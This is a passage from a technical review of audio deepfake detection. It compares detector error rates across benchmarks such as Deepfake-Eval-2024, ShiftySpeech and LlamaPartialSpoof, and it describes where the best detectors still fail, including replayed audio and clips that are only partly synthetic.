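Commercial detectors have since become much more accurate. In 2025, Whispeak had an EER of 9.92% on this test and Resemble 16.29%. Selvarajan and colleagues quote leaderboard figures from November 2026 of 0.71% for a newer Whispeak version, 0.45% for a newer Resemble version, 0.38% for Modulate and 0.79% for Hiya. Their own company, Neural Defend, reports 0.14% for its detector ARCAS 290M, which made 521 errors on 680,774 recordings. On crowdsourced speech with unseen attacks and codecs, these systems do as well as the best 2019 entries did on clean studio speech.

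### Recordings that people suspected

Benchmarks whose fakes were generated for the test don't show which fakes circulate. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects media that people flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Most came through posts on X and through TrueMedia.org, a free service that journalists and fact-checkers used to check media. The audio part has 56.5 hours in 42 languages, of which 19.9 hours are fake.

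Such material is difficult to label, so the team traced recordings to their original sources and relied on professional fact-checkers where possible. If that failed, they called a recording fake only when it sounded wrong to them and at least two commercial detectors flagged it as fake. They left out anything they could not classify. A second check of 342 audio items found disagreement on 7.9%, mostly about whether an item should count as "unknown".

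They tested three published detectors, which had separated fake from genuine speech almost perfectly on the 2019 evaluation partition, then fine-tuned each on 60% of the new collection and tested it on the rest. The first column of figures is the AUC, the probability that a random fake gets a higher fakeness score from the detector than a random genuine recording. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

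| Detector | AUC on 2019 LA | AUC on the 2024 audio | EER on the 2024 audio (%) | EER after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 55.22 | 16.99 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 48.20 | 20.91 |
| P3, with a pretrained front end | 1.00 | 0.58 | 43.00 | 15.38 |

All three performed close to chance. At its default threshold, P3 labelled every clip as fake, including the genuine ones. Fine-tuning helped greatly, but the test clips then came from the same collection as the fine-tuning clips, with the same platforms and the same year's generators.

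The best of eight commercial detectors classified 89% of the audio correctly. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts are right at least 90% of the time, based on how often their own labellers agreed. The detector's figure is probably a little too high, because commercial detectors helped decide some of the labels.

These error rates are probably too high for ordinary internet audio. People submit a clip to TrueMedia.org when they cannot tell whether it is real, so the collection has a larger share of hard cases, both real and fake. The rates may be about right for a newsroom, which receives similar clips.

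The fine-tuned detectors' accuracy also fell by about 18% on clips with background music, which any forger can add, and the share of fakes they missed rose by about 26%. Accuracy was about 7% lower on non-English speech.

### Detectors trained on broader data

Garg and colleagues argue against using more varied training data to lower these error rates. Their detector trained on HiFi-GAN fakes alone had an average EER of 9.14% on ShiftySpeech, while those trained on six vocoders had between 13.57% and 14.79%. Adding training speakers beyond four improved results little. A group of five detectors, each trained on four speakers and HiFi-GAN copies, reached 5.70% on In-the-Wild, lower than any earlier result they list. They suspect that training on fakes from older, cruder vocoders leads a detector to rely on flaws that better generators no longer produce.

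*Teffic-Audio* (July 2026), by contrast, reports an EER of 1.454% with one threshold for all 14 test sets of the Speech DF Arena. In Dowerah and colleagues' paper, the best open detector trained on 2019 speech had an EER of 15.68%. *Teffic-Audio*'s training data combine 14 collections of fakes with nearly two million extra genuine utterances from five speech corpora. To stop the largest collections from dominating, each training round uses 1,000 fakes from each generator and an equal total of genuine utterances, spread evenly over their sources. Half of the training clips are also altered at random with noise, echo, codecs or lost packets.

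Differences in the training data help reconcile the two findings. Garg and colleagues added vocoders to recordings of a single reader, so only the fake speech became more varied, and much of that added variety was out of date. Teffic-Audio also added genuine speech, and its sampling kept each old generator's share of the training small.

Part of Teffic-Audio's advantage comes from having used the training parts of the collections that supply 10 of the 14 test sets. Those test sets are therefore closer to its training data than to that of a detector trained only on ASVspoof 2019. An EER of 1.454% shows that one detector can handle many known kinds of audio, but it is weaker evidence of how well the detector would do on a collection not yet published.

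Neural Defend's results for ARCAS 290M cover ten newer benchmarks, with one unchanged model and no tuning to any of them. On ShiftySpeech, the company reports an EER of 0.94% over almost 2.8 million recordings. That is not directly comparable with Garg and colleagues' 9.14%, which averages separate EERs for each vocoder and domain. The remaining errors are concentrated in one source:

| Source of the recordings | EER (%) |
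|---|---|
| Japanese read speech | 0.02 |
| Podcasts | 0.28 |
| Audiobooks | 0.38 |
| Mandarin read speech | 0.59 |
| YouTube | 5.42 |

YouTube audio accounts for 11,975 of the 18,197 missed fakes and for 646 of the 690 false rejections. The vocoder also matters, and BigVGAN produced more of the missed fakes than any other vocoder. On another benchmark, SpeechFake, 635 of the 665 missed fakes were BigVGAN copies of genuine speech.

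### What the best detectors still miss

On ML-ITW, the social media collection, ARCAS 290M had an EER of 11.05%, compared with 49.40% for the detector trained on 2019 speech and 27.65% for the same design trained on SpoofCeleb, a large corpus of celebrity speech. At its normal threshold, ARCAS 290M caught 79% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine recordings. The share of fakes it caught ranged from 93% on TikTok to 66% on RedNote, and from 97% in Spanish to 23% in Russian, though there were only 44 Russian fakes. Lowering the threshold would not recover most of the missed fakes, because 72% of them scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means certainly fake.

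Replay through a loudspeaker is a second gap. On EchoFake, the detector caught 99.8% of the original fakes and 57.6% of the replayed ones.

The third involves recordings that are only partly fake, which the 2019 corpus does not contain. In LlamaPartialSpoof, a program rewrites a phrase in a real recording and a cloned voice speaks the new words. The share of these fakes that the detector caught depended almost entirely on how much of the clip was synthetic:

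| Synthetic share of the clip | Fakes caught (%) |
|---|---|
| All of it | 99.97 |
| 50% or more | 95.08 |
| 25–50% | 65.17 |
| 10–25% | 26.73 |
| Under 10% | 4.00 |

The detector gives one score to the whole file, so a long stretch of genuine speech outweighs a short insertion. A detector that scored each moment separately might do better on such files, but it would have more chances to raise a false alarm.

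PartialEdit, a related benchmark, contains VCTK sentences with a single word replaced. The detector caught 31% to 37% of these edits. It caught all of them when the entire file had also passed through the editing program's neural codec, so in those files it was evidently responding to the codec rather than the changed word.
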